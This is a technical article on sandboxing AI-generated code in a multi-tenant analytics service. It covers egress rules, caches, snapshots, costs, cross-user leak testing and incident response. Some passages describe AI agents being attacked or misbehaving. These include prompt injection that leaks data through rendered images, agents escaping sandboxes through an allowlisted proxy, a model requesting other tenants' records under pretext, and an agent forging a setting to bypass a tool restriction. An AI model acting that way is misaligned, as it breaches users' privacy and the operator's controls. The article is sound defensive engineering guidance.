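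AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley, so this account of its position comes only from AIR, which sells security products. Vercel does not mention the flaw in its firewall documentation, which it last updated on 16 September, before AIR's announcement. Until Vercel publishes a fix, customers with sensitive data have a good reason to block all connections, since this attack needs at least one approved server.

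Hostile code may also attack an approved server. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through flaws in a package proxy on their sandbox's allowlist, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026). An internal server on an allowlist therefore needs patches as quickly as one that faces the public internet, even if only sandboxes can reach it.

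### The answer as a way out

A data assistant has to return an answer, so information can leave its sandbox through that answer even without a network connection. NVIDIA's testers got agents to reveal secrets from their own environment in the chat, even though the agents' operators had blocked outbound connections.

Searching answers for passwords helps catch accidental leaks, but a program can reverse or encode a password before printing it. The operator can't close this path because the product has to return answers to users. The reliable protection against a malicious user is to keep everything that user isn't allowed to see out of the sandbox.

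If the attack came in a document, the answer goes to the honest analyst, but displaying it can still leak data because her browser is outside the sandbox and has its own internet connection. Willison (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to users' own inboxes without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from external websites, and displaying one sent a request to that website. An attacker could hide stolen data in the request.

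The example service should treat the program's output as untrusted. It can show text as plain text, save charts as image files on its own server, and prevent the answer page from loading anything from other servers. Links need care too, because a web address can contain data, and the analyst might send that data to another site by clicking the link.

### Package caches, logs and shared folders

Many services keep downloaded libraries in a shared package cache so that each sandbox doesn't have to fetch them again. If sandboxes can write to this cache, one user's code can replace pandas with an altered version that later sessions will load. The attack reaches other users without a sandbox escape, and it continues after the attacker's sandbox is gone. The cache should be read-only for sandboxes, and a separate process should fill it. NVIDIA recommends allowing packages only from repositories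 the operator has validated and blocking installations from arbitrary URLs.

A per-user cache would avoid the problem but save much less time. The operator can instead build a fixed set of data packages into the snapshot. Users can request other packages, which the operator can check and add to the next snapshot.

**Logs.** Operators need logs because isolation also hides what code is doing. Companies that use Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic now lets them export event records afterwards. AWS records every command it executes in an AgentCore Runtime session. If a command contains a password, the log will too, and far more people may be able to read it there.

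In November 2026, an attacker got into a server at NEAR AI, which runs language models for customers, through a flaw in the software that runs the models, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). The breach exposed logs containing two customers' access keys, which NEAR AI has since revoked. The keys would have been just as useful to an attacker who got in through generated code, although generated code did not cause this breach.

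The service should remove secrets before it writes a log entry, keep each tenant's logs separate, and prevent sandboxes from reading any of them. Logged text can also be dangerous when a language model reads it, for example to summarise the logs. After Anthropic's password exercise, a researcher posted the successful prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of its AI agents read that chat. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

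**Shared folders.** A *mount* makes a folder from the host or a storage service appear inside the sandbox. Letting several users' sandboxes write to the same folder removes much of the isolation between them. The analyst's sandbox needs a read-only folder containing her spreadsheet and an empty folder for results, and no other session should be able to open either one.

File restrictions have to be enforced from outside the sandbox. AWS notes that file permissions on AgentCore's persistent storage have no effect within a session, so code can mark a file as read-only and still change it. Claude Cowork offers folders that are read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option prevents code from deleting a user's work but may not stop code from overwriting it.

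The control plane needs to check results before delivering them to the user. Code could save a symbolic link that is named like a chart but points to a file elsewhere on the host. If the control plane followed the link when collecting the results, it would deliver that file to the user. Anthropic advises working out where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed. The example service doesn't need links in its results, so it can reject them all and accept only ordinary files of the expected types.

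## What isolation costs in delay, capacity and lost functions

A sandbox uses memory from the moment it starts until the service deletes it, including while the analyst reads her chart. The operator therefore pays for idle time too, and the idle timeout affects the bill more than almost any other setting.

### How many sandboxes are alive at once

The number of sandboxes in use equals the number of sessions that start each minute times the number of minutes each sandbox stays alive. At peak, the example service starts 400 sessions an hour, or 6.67 a minute. Suppose each user does their five minutes of work in one stretch. With a 15-minute idle timeout, each sandbox then lives for 20 minutes:

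6.67 × 20 = 133 sandboxes

With a two-minute timeout, each lives for seven minutes:

6.67 × 7 = 47 sandboxes

In both cases only about 33 of them are doing any work.

At 25 sandboxes per host, the service needs six hosts for the average of 133 sandboxes with the longer timeout, and two for the average of 47 with the shorter one. Demand will sometimes be well above average, though. If users arrive independently, six hosts would be too few about 7% of the time, and two would be too few more than a quarter of the time. One extra host in each case makes a shortage very rare, so in practice the service needs seven hosts with the longer timeout or three with the shorter one.

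The short timeout also causes restarts, which the formula leaves out. If the analyst studies her chart for three minutes before asking for it by region, her sandbox is already gone, and the service has to start another one and reload the spreadsheet. The figure of 47 is therefore a best case.

### The monthly bill

The bill also depends on usage outside peak hours. We assume 20 working days a month, each with three peak hours at 400 sessions an hour and eight quieter hours at 100, and no use at night or on weekends. That makes 40,000 sessions a month, or 40 per user. We also assume that each sandbox has 2 GB of memory and one virtual processor (vCPU).

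The prices below are AWS's list prices in autumn 2026. AWS charges $0.1632 an hour for a server with 4 vCPUs and 16 GB of memory. Twenty-five sandboxes need about four times that much memory, so the table assumes a host that costs $0.65 an hour. A host with the virtualization support that Firecracker needs may cost more.

| Arrangement | 15-minute timeout | Two-minute timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Own hosts, running all month | $3,290 | $1,410 |
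| Own hosts, switched on and off with demand | $483 | $326 |
| Lambda MicroVMs | $1,805 | $713 |
| AgentCore's code interpreter | $550 | $387 |

The second row assumes that at least two hosts run during working hours, so that one can fail without stopping the service.

AWS charges $0.0000276944 per vCPU-second and $0.0000036667 per gigabyte-second for Lambda MicroVMs, or about 12.6 cents an hour for each sandbox. It charges this rate both when the analyst's code is running and when she is reading. Starting 40,000 sandboxes from a 2 GB snapshot adds $124.

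The code interpreter is cheaper because AWS doesn't charge for an idle processor. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, customers pay for the processor time they use and for memory at the highest level the session has reached so far. The table assumes the processor is fully busy and the session uses 2 GB of memory for all five minutes, so a real bill could be lower.

Memory charges continue until the session ends, but AWS's own pricing example counts only the minutes when code is running. It prices a data-analysis assistant with 10,000 requests a month, each running code three times, at $109.40. If each request had its own 4 GB session that sat idle for 15 minutes afterward, the idle memory would add $94.50 to that total.

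Microsoft instead bills Azure's built-in code interpreter sessions in one-hour increments, so a seven-minute session costs the same as a 20-minute one. A short timeout can raise the bill, because a user who returns after the session has ended starts a new one, which is billed for another hour. Telkom University's *New*, a copy of Microsoft's 2024 preview announcement, gives the price at that time as $0.03 per session-hour. At that rate, 40,000 sessions would cost $1,200 with either timeout. The current price depends on the customer's agreement, according to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps pricing*.

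These bills exclude staff, data transfer and the language model, but even the most expensive arrangement in the table costs $3.29 per user per month, and part of that would go to servers even with a single shared process. AWS's prices for Lambda's tenant mode show the extra charge for separation more directly. In AWS's example, 1,000 tenants make 10 million calls a month, and separate environments account for $33.40 of the $368.74 bill.

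A hostile or careless user can make the bill much larger. Under load, a Lambda microVM can grow to four times its normal size, where it costs about 50 cents an hour. A program that keeps calculating never triggers the idle timeout, so 100 such sessions could cost about $400 in eight hours. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends a fixed termination time for every microVM. Limiting sessions per user also caps this cost.

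### Warm pools, snapshots and suspension

A warm pool removes the start-up delay only if it is large enough for the users who arrive while replacements start. The slowest start that Sivaraman and colleagues measured took 17.4 seconds, and about two users would arrive in that time at peak. A pool of ten is more than enough for that, but if a tenant holds a training session and 50 people log in at once, 40 of them will wait.

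Keeping ten sandboxes waiting during working hours would cost about $277 a month at Lambda's rates. On the operator's own hosts, waiting sandboxes can use the spare capacity already kept for busy periods. Microsoft keeps a pool of its built-in sessions ready and starts billing only when it assigns one to a customer. Customers who run their own containers in sessions pay for dedicated servers, and the number of servers depends on how many sessions are active or waiting.

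Snapshots reduce the need for a standby pool. In an AWS example, a company that runs 10,000 security scans and build jobs a month replaces a large pool with snapshots. Launching from snapshots costs $31 of its $1,124 bill. AWS doesn't say what the pool had cost, so we can't tell how much the company saves. AWS advises removing temporary files and build tools before taking a snapshot to keep it small.

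Suspension saves a running sandbox's memory and disk when the user stops sending requests and restores them when the next request arrives, so the analyst's cleaned data is still in memory when she returns. AWS charges nothing for computing while the sandbox is suspended, but it charges for the copying. Writing 2 GB costs $0.0076 and reading it back costs $0.0031, which together equal the cost of about five minutes of running time. Suspension therefore saves money only if the user stays away for more than about five minutes afterwards.

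Suspending microVMs saves money when users take longer breaks. If the example service suspends each microVM after two idle minutes and keeps the saved state for four hours, the monthly bill is about $1,050, compared with $1,805 for letting it run for 15 minutes and then deleting everything. Each time a user returns and leaves again, the bill rises by about 1.5 cents. If every session included one return, the total would be about $1,650.

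In AWS's example for coding assistants, a hundred developers use their sandboxes for 2.5 hours of an eight-hour day, and the bill is $1,241 a month. At AWS's prices, it would be about $2,500 if the machines kept running through the idle hours.

AWS counts suspended time towards a Lambda microVM's eight-hour limit, so an analyst who starts a session at nine in the morning cannot continue it the next day.

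AgentCore's newer runtime for whole agents reclaims unused memory after 120 seconds, but it charges 79% more for memory and 43% more for processor use than the older runtime. For five minutes of work and a 15-minute timeout, it would cost about $600 a month even if idle memory fell to the billing minimum, compared with $550 at the older prices. The newer runtime therefore saves money only for sessions with longer breaks.

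### What copies of a snapshot must not share

According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot contains memory, all files on the disk and any open network connections. Every sandbox that starts from it has the same contents. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) identified the danger this poses for secrets, identifiers and numbers that a program must use only once.

Two sandboxes started from the same snapshot can generate the same random numbers. A typical generator calculates each number from a value in memory, and the snapshot may include that value. If the analyst's sandbox and a stranger's each use these numbers to create a secret link to a finished chart, the stranger can work out the analyst's link from their own.

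AWS's remedy is to create identifiers and secrets in a step that runs once in each copy, after the new microVM starts. Programs should also take random values from the operating system, because those values differ between copies. AWS supplies a version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, that it has modified to work safely with snapshots. Python's ordinary random module sets its starting value when a program first imports it. If that happens before the snapshot, every analyst who asks for a random sample of customers may get the same rows.

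The operator also has to erase passwords and tokens used during the build. An open database connection counts as a credential, even if no password remains on the disk, because code in every copy could use it. AWS advises using separate permissions for building an image and for running it.

A suspended session is a snapshot as well, but it contains the analyst's data and belongs to her alone. Microsoft's newer sandbox product lets customers clone a sandbox from a saved copy of its memory and disk. Cloning is useful for a prepared image with no user data, but a clone of the analyst's session would contain her data and any token still in memory.

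When a suspended session resumes, it may have dead connections and expired tokens. AWS advises checking both, along with any stored data. The example service should also recheck the analyst's login, because her company may have withdrawn her access in the meantime.

### How widely companies use per-session sandboxes

As of 19 November 2024, Microsoft Copilot used over 400,000 dynamic sessions a day, according to *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* (Chu, 2024). Each conversation that needed a session had its own Hyper-V sandbox. That daily total averages 4.6 new sessions a second and is about 200 times the example service's 2,000 sessions on a working day. If each session lasted 20 minutes, about 5,600 would exist at any moment.

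The figure is Microsoft's own and almost two years old, and Chu wrote that usage was growing rapidly. Later announcements name more users but don't update the count. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes and Microsoft's hosted agents now run on the same infrastructure as Azure's newer sandbox product. *Even simpler to Safely Execute AI-generated Code* (Kalis, 2026) advertises hundreds to thousands of sessions at once.

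AWS says Firecracker handles more than 15 trillion calls to Lambda functions a month. This is good evidence that Firecracker works at scale, but it isn't a count of users who have their own sandbox for AI-generated code. One environment can serve many calls, and most of these functions are probably code that customers wrote for themselves.

### What users and developers lose

**Lost state.** When a sandbox ends, the analyst loses her files, variables and intermediate results. Suspending the sandbox instead preserves them for a few hours. For longer gaps, the service can save her spreadsheet and the programs it ran, then rerun the programs in a clean sandbox. That takes time, and the results may differ if a program used random numbers or live data. Azure's newer sandboxes can keep state in snapshots and storage volumes, but customers must create, suspend and delete the sandboxes themselves.

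Customers who need a package that Azure's Python sessions lack can supply their own container, as Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps custom container sessions* explains. They then pay for dedicated servers and have to update the container themselves. Lambda MicroVMs ran only on ARM64 processors at launch, according to *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026). Packages containing code compiled for other processors won't run there without an ARM64 version.

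When a sandbox limits network access, a blocked connection often looks like an ordinary fault. Lambda MicroVMs, for example, block outgoing UDP traffic by default, which stops name lookups in containers inside the microVM. A developer sees a message that a website doesn't exist and may spend hours looking for a mistake in the program. Clear error messages from the service help, and the server can fetch known data before the code starts. But if the analyst's question needs a website that nobody anticipated, someone still has to review it and add it to the egress allowlist, or the assistant has to decline the question.

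**Isolation makes debugging harder.** By the time a developer investigates a failed chart, the sandbox is usually gone. AWS lets developers open a command line inside a running microVM, but this also gives them access to the customer's data. The command line can't help when a microVM fails its start-up step, because AWS may shut it down before it counts as running. AWS does record a reason when a microVM ends unexpectedly.

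Kalis describes a more general remedy, linking the sandbox's records to the application's. A developer can then follow one request from the question through the model to the execution. The operator can also save the failed program and its error message and rerun it on invented data. But some faults appear only with the real spreadsheet, and the developer needs the customer's permission to use it.

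A sandbox failure can disable the whole product, as Anthropic learned with Claude Cowork. The first version ran the agent inside a virtual machine, so users could do nothing if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and left only code execution inside, which let Claude respond and help find the fault even when the machine failed. The example service should likewise keep its conversation with the model outside the sandbox.

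Companies could not use their security software inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. This software monitors the programs on a computer for signs of an attack, but the whole virtual machine appears to it as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but says these are not the same as live monitoring. An attack may be over before anyone reads the log, and the log may show only a successful request that the agent had permission to make.

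Monitoring a sandbox from the host is more reliable than installing monitoring software inside it, where hostile code with administrator rights could switch the software off or feed it false information. The host can record network connections, memory and processor use without trusting anything in the sandbox, but it can't see which file a program read or why. In the example service, though, generated code has no reason to contact the internet, so even one attempted connection deserves an alert.

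### Buying isolation or running it

The main work in running a sandbox service is keeping it up to date. A managed service takes over some of that work, but how much depends on the product.

| What needs updates | Azure's built-in Python sessions | Lambda MicroVMs | Own hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts and virtualization software | Microsoft | AWS | The operator |
| Operating system in the sandbox | Microsoft | AWS publishes versions, and the operator rebuilds the image | The operator |
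| Data packages | Microsoft, for those it preinstalls | The operator | The operator |

An AWS customer can easily overlook the need to rebuild a microVM image. For ordinary Lambda functions, AWS installs updates if the customer chooses automatic mode, according to AWS's *Understanding the shared responsibility model for Lambda runtime management*. But a microVM image is a snapshot that contains the old software, so a new version has no effect until the operator builds a new image.

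AWS eventually forces the operator to rebuild images on a newer base version. For 30 days before a base version expires, customers can run existing images but can't build new ones on it. Once it expires, the old images no longer start. In rare cases AWS recalls a version immediately because of a critical security problem. This protects users from a known flaw, but it could stop the example service in the middle of a working day. The operator should therefore automate the rebuild and test it before it is urgent.

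Operators with their own hosts have no such deadline, so they can fall behind on updates. After a security update, they have to rebuild their snapshots and replace every sandbox in the warm pool, since those started with the old software. Suspended sessions also contain the old software. A maximum lifetime of eight hours, like AWS's, limits how long those sessions can last.

AWS's managed service, Lambda MicroVMs, was available in only five regions at launch, which may rule it out for customers who must keep data in a particular country. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who put the smallest setup at $3.03 a day, more than nine times the price of Fargate Spot, AWS's discounted container service. The daily figure matches AWS's price list, but the comparison is with Spot capacity that AWS can withdraw at short notice. The figure also assumes a microVM that runs all day, whereas the analyst's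 runs for minutes.

The example service would save little by running its own hosts. With a 15-minute timeout, they would cost $483 a month if their capacity matched demand perfectly, only $67 less than AgentCore's code interpreter. The saving over Lambda MicroVMs would be $1,322 a month, which would pay for perhaps a day or two of an engineer's time. At Copilot's 2024 volume, 200 times as large, the saving over Lambda MicroVMs would be about $264,000 a month at list prices, enough to pay for a team.

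## Testing whether one user can reach another

A tester who types attacks into the question box mostly tests the language model. If the model refuses, no hostile code runs, and the tester learns nothing about the sandbox. A test of isolation should therefore assume sanitization has failed. The tester bypasses the model and filter and runs their own code directly in the sandbox, with the highest privileges generated code could obtain.

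*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of test can differ on llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on a user's own hardware and can save and restore conversations. Two clients each had a valid access key. When the second client requested the first one's saved conversation, the server restored it in all 200 trials. A model then continued the conversation, and the researchers checked whether its answer contained the first client's secret. Gemma and Qwen each repeated the secret in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 of 50, and Phi-4 in one of 50. Someone who tested Phi-4 only by asking it questions could have reported a 2% leak rate, even though the server restored the other client's conversation every time.

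Baig, Gillani and colleagues (*The Stochastic Deputy*, 2026) found a similar gap in a tool that let the model choose whose records to read. When given a plausible pretext, the model requested another tenant's records in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned them every time. In the other 15 trials, no records leaked only because the model didn't request them.

Prompt tests are still useful for checking the filter, but an operator should report them separately. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data, but notes that the experiment covered only leaks through prompts.

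### Two test users and marked data

The example service needs two test users, A and B, from different tenants. A second round of tests should put both users in the same tenant, because the analyst's 50 colleagues may not all have access to the same data.

B's account contains only invented data with markers in it. Ibrahim and colleagues generated a new random identifier for each request and recorded where it went. They first checked that it wasn't already in the place they would search. Each identifier had 122 random bits, so an accidental match was practically impossible. The example service should use separate markers for B's spreadsheet, a variable in memory, a database record, a saved chart and a log entry, so that if A's code finds one, the tester knows where it came from.

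If A's search doesn't find B's markers, the search itself may be faulty. The tester should also run it as B, in B's own sandbox, where it must find the markers. The tester can also deliberately break a boundary in a test copy of the service, for example by making B's folder visible to A, and confirm that the test fails.

State left over from one trial can affect the next. *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on code interpreters, restores the environment's state after each case and resets everything after 30 cases. A cross-user test should start every trial with new sandboxes unless it is testing reuse. Most trials can run in a copy of the service, but some should use dummy accounts in the live service, since a copy won't reveal a mistake that exists only in production.

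### Eight checks

| Check | Pass condition | Sign of failure | Likely misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A's code can open only A's files and shared read-only files | B's marker appears in a folder or download | Sandboxes share a writable folder, or downloads skip the ownership check |
| Memory after termination | After B's sandbox ends, A's new sandbox on the same host has none of B's markers | B's marker appears in memory or temporary disk space | One process serves several users, or the host reuses storage without clearing it |
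| Network | A can't reach B's sandbox, the host, the control plane's internal addresses or an unapproved server | A test server or name server records contact from A | Sandboxes share an open network, or the rules leave name lookups open |
| Credentials | A's code finds no credential, or only one that opens A's data and expires on time | A credential from A's sandbox opens B's record | All sessions share a role, or the platform adds a token by default |
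| Swapped session identifiers | The server refuses B's identifier under A's login, for every operation | A sees B's files or output, or runs code in B's session | The server checks the login but not who owns the session |
| Reused pool members | Every sandbox A receives is new | A finds B's marker, a running process or a changed startup file | Sandboxes return to the pool after a timeout or cancellation |
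| Shared caches | A gets none of B's content, and B's earlier requests don't speed up A's | A loads a package B altered, or response times reveal what B asked | Sandboxes can write to the cache, or the cache ignores who is asking |
| Exhausted resources | The host stops A's program at its limit, and B's work takes its usual time | B's program slows down, fails or can't start | Limits are missing, or A's code can remove them from inside |

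Ibrahim and colleagues ran sessions for 12 tenants one after another in the same server process, then searched its memory and recovered prompts from 11 of them. Clearing the places where they knew prompts remained cut the recovered text by 69%, but they could still recover some text from each of the same 11 tenants. A tester should therefore count how many users are affected rather than how many copies of the data remain.

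In a separate experiment, the researchers found no markers in the memory they examined after the server process had ended. They caution that this doesn't prove the physical memory had been overwritten. An operator with its own hosts can also search the host's memory. On a managed service, the tester can check only what user A's new sandbox can read, and usually can't choose to place that sandbox on user B's old host.

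Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation*, part of the cloud security company's PEACH framework, calls for hosts to refuse incoming connections from other hosts even if outgoing connections are already blocked. This protects other tenants if an attacker removes the outgoing limits on their own host. The same applies to sandboxes, so the tester has to check the outgoing and incoming blocks separately. To check the incoming block, they can remove the outgoing restrictions on user A's sandbox in a test copy of the system and see whether user B's sandbox still refuses the connection.

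The tester should try every credential that A's code finds, both inside and outside the sandbox. On Kubernetes, this includes the service token that the platform can mount automatically, which Podala Narasimha advises switching off for code sandboxes. AWS lets customers run AgentCore agents on servers in their own account, where several agents can share a session. AWS warns that code from any of these agents can read all the others' credentials, which a test with one agent per session would miss.

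User A should try to run code, upload, download and list files, and resume or end a session using user B's session identifier. For the pool test, B's sessions should end in different ways, including a crash, a timeout and a cancellation. A should then keep opening new sessions until it has gone through every sandbox in the pool, because B's old sandbox may not be the next one assigned.

A shared cache can reveal one user's data to another even if it never returns that data. Model servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), researchers used a shared cache of this kind to recover large parts of other users' questions.

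Ibrahim and colleagues sent each of four models 50 requests whose beginnings were cached and 50 whose beginnings weren't. Gemma took 318 milliseconds to start answering the cached group and 2,998 milliseconds for the other. For all four models, response time alone separated the groups perfectly, even over a real internet connection. User A can run the same comparison using a prompt that user B has already sent. If an outside company runs the model, the operator should ask whether its cache is separate for each customer, though the operator's own users might share one even if it is.

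**Exhausted resources.** *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025), another code interpreter benchmark, lists exhausted processors, memory leaks and full disks as risks. A's program should try to use up each resource in turn while B creates an ordinary chart on the same host. The tester should decide beforehand how much B's chart may be delayed. A should also try to open too many sessions and database connections, because these can shut B out even when every sandbox stays within its memory limit. These tests should run on a host that serves no customers.

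### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose A fails to reach B's data in 300 independent trials of one check. If the true leak rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 3/*n* as a shortcut for the upper bound when there are no events in *n* trials and *n* is above 30.

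The example service handles 2,000 sessions on a working day, so a 1% risk in every session would still mean about 20 leaks a day. To bring the upper bound down to one leak in a month's 40,000 sessions, the tester would need 120,000 trials without a leak. Testing alone can't realistically rule out a very rare leak.

The trials also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that many related actions within one trial don't count as extra trials. Suppose one new host in ten starts with a faulty network rule, and the tester runs all 300 trials on six hosts. There is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six has the fault, in which case the test will miss it. For this kind of fault, testing 20 more hosts is far more useful than running 3,000 more trials on the same six.

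If the server doesn't check who owns a session, one attempt will normally reveal it, and another would give the same result. Repeated trials are more useful for faults that depend on timing, load or which host runs the session.

The bound also depends on what the tester counts as a leak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the scoring rule defines the event being counted, and therefore its rate. A search for exact markers misses encoded copies, partial copies and leaks through differences in response time.

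None of this limits what an attacker can do by changing methods. Baig and colleagues write that passing a number of trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". In their experiment, they removed the option to name a tenant, so the tool offered no way to ask for another tenant's records. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent bypassed the tool by forging a setting that determined which records it could see. A tester who checked only the tool's official inputs would have missed this.

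*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can adapt. So the fixed checks should run automatically, and a skilled tester should spend several days looking for other routes. The tester's report should list the routes they didn't try. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, ran llama.cpp's model-file reader more than 12 million times without a crash, but limited their conclusion to the files, settings and methods they had tested.

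### Can a grade replace the test?

Two published schemes grade isolation. The newer one, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, appeared in March 2026 and scores products on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. The strength scale runs from 0 to 4:

- 0: no enforcement
- 1: the code can ignore or bypass the restriction
- 2: separate software enforces it, but the operator can change it
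- 3: the kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session
- 4: the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates it

The result is a row of seven scores, which shows unevenness that a single overall grade would hide. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives the sandbox service E2B a 4 for separation from the host because it uses Firecracker, but a 1 for credentials because they are in environment variables that the code can read.

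But the scores describe products rather than the particular configuration an operator runs. Under the scheme's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a product gets credit for an optional protection even if it is off by default, though the notes include a warning. A combination of products gets the highest score that any of them has on each layer, which is too generous if the stronger product controls only part of the traffic.

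For a service with many users, the most serious gap is that none of the seven layers covers whether a request reaches the right person's sandbox. A product could score 4 on every layer even if the application connects another user to the analyst's session.

Most of the evidence is also weak. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder praises the scheme but notes that nearly every score comes from documentation instead of hands-on tests. He also says it does not cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person. The scheme's page lists it as version 1.0, pending community review.

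The project's ast-probe program tests a sandbox from the inside. An operator can run it after each update and compare the scores. It tests the network only by contacting well-known public addresses, so it wouldn't detect an open route from A's sandbox to B's. It also can't detect monitoring on the host, and it gives no credential score if it finds no credentials to test.

PEACH is older and fits the example service's problem better. The reviewer lists every interface customers can use, judges how complex each one is, and notes whether tenants share it. They then identify what separates the tenants and check five things: privileges, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. Hygiene means removing leftover secrets, software and logs that could help an attacker.

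Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* says containers are usually adequate for simple interfaces but not enough on their own for complex ones. An interface that runs arbitrary Python is among the most complex, so PEACH also suggests using virtual machines for the example service.

PEACH gives no numerical grade, so two reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same service. It is written for tenants, so the operator also has to apply each question to individual users. Some answers don't apply as well to users. For example, a separate encryption key per user protects stored files if someone attaches the wrong disk, but not data that the running code has already decrypted. Wiz's *Resources* limits the framework to unauthorised access between tenants and recommends it as one part of a wider review.

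PEACH is the better guide to designing and reviewing the example service, while the taxonomy is useful for comparing products and asking vendors precise questions. The two-user test is still necessary because only a test can show that the running service differs from its design.

That difference is often an ordinary mistake. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute benchmark in which language models found and exploited weaknesses planted in containers. Operators should therefore remove unnecessary privileges and check container settings regularly.

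### Checks after launch

A service that passes every check can fail a month later because someone loosened a network rule to fix a customer's problem. Wiz calls this *isolation drift* and recommends repeating the review before every major version and running automated tests in between.

The operator should keep the approved settings in version control and compare the live ones with them every day. The comparison should cover shared folders, network rules, roles, resource limits and time limits. The two-user test should run after any change to the host, sandbox image, snapshot, cache or login system, and before the new version reaches customers. Running 300 trials, each running two sandboxes for a minute, would cost about $3 at the Lambda MicroVMs prices used earlier.

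**Alerts on denied access.** A blocked attempt means that a control worked, but it may also be the only warning of an attack. The example service should alert someone when:

- a user sends another user's session identifier
- code tries to reach another sandbox, the control plane or an unapproved destination
- anyone uses a dummy credential that the operator planted as a trap
- a sandbox stops sending its usual records

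If hostile code switches off logging from inside, the last alert may be the only sign of it. AWS warns that an agent with administrator rights can turn off logging on AgentCore servers in a customer's own account, though AWS can still shut down the server.

Each run of the two-user test should trigger the relevant alerts. If the service blocks A but nobody is alerted, the alerting part of the test has failed. The operator should also measure how long an alert takes to reach a person and how many alerts come from harmless activity. A data package that checks for updates every time it starts could generate hundreds of alerts a day, and staff would soon stop reading them.

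**A withdrawal drill.** The team should practise cutting off one user before it has to do so during an attack. The test user needs a running session, a suspended session, a saved chart and a copy of their database token outside the sandbox. The team then follows these steps and times each one:

1. Block the user's login and refuse new sessions, so that nobody can open a replacement.
2. Revoke the user's tokens, including any that the control plane could renew.
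3. Disconnect the running sandbox from the network. If investigators need its contents, save a copy where only they can open it.
4. Stop the running sandbox from the host, and delete the suspended one or lock it away as evidence.
5. Try the old token, session identifier and download link from another computer. All of them must fail.
6. Confirm that the other users on the same host kept working.

The copied token is the most likely to cause trouble, because stopping the sandbox doesn't affect it. If database credentials last 15 minutes and the team can't cancel them early, an attacker could keep reading the user's records for up to 15 minutes after the sandbox is gone. The team can shorten that period by issuing shorter-lived credentials, or eliminate it by blocking that user at the database.

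## Responding to a reported bypass: patch, isolate or both

Suppose the example service still runs everyone's code in one process behind a filter. On Monday morning, a researcher reports that she can word a question so that the resulting program gets past the filter. The team could respond like this:

1. On the first day, switch off code execution or restrict it to a few trusted people.
2. Install the patch, if there is one, and confirm that the running version includes it.
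3. Spend a fixed time, perhaps three days, looking for other routes to the same effect.
4. List everything the process could reach since the flaw first appeared, and replace every credential on the list.
5. Decide whether the design has to change.

**Limiting exposure.** n8n is a platform for automating business workflows. Its users write short pieces of JavaScript called expressions, and some have several times found ways to take over the server with them. Corgea's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* recommends letting only fully trusted users create or edit workflows until the operator can upgrade. For a flaw in n8n's Python feature, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68668* suggests switching off either Python or the whole component that runs users' code.

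Restricting accounts may not be enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-27493* describes how someone without an account could make n8n run an expression by submitting a form, if a workflow used the form's contents in a certain way. A supplier's spreadsheet gives outsiders a similar route into the example service. Switching off code execution for everyone is safer, and the assistant can still offer a few standard charts that the company's programmers wrote.

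n8n fixed its February 2026 flaws in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1, one for each release line it supported. The team has to check which line each server runs and install the matching version. It has to do this quickly because public advisories often link to the code changes that fix a flaw, and attackers can read those too. If no patch exists, as with PandasAI's March 2026 flaws, code execution has to stay off until the team can isolate it.

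After a bypass is reported, the team should ask what made it possible and where else the same thing could happen. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before Claude Code's user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project with a command in its settings file, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The other two cases were similar. Anthropic fixed all three by not reading a project's settings until the user accepts. A team that receives one such report could list everything its product reads before asking for consent, and might find the other cases itself.

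If the researcher's program reached the operating system through one permitted library, the team should check all the other permitted libraries. It should also try the same program through an uploaded spreadsheet.

The team also needs to establish what the process could reach, because a patch doesn't undo the theft of a password. After one n8n flaw, BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escapes in n8n AI Platform Enable Full Server Takeover* told operators to assume that attackers already had every credential stored on an unpatched server. The period to examine starts when the team first installed a vulnerable version, which may be long before the bypass was reported. If the logs don't go back that far, the team can't rule out an earlier theft.

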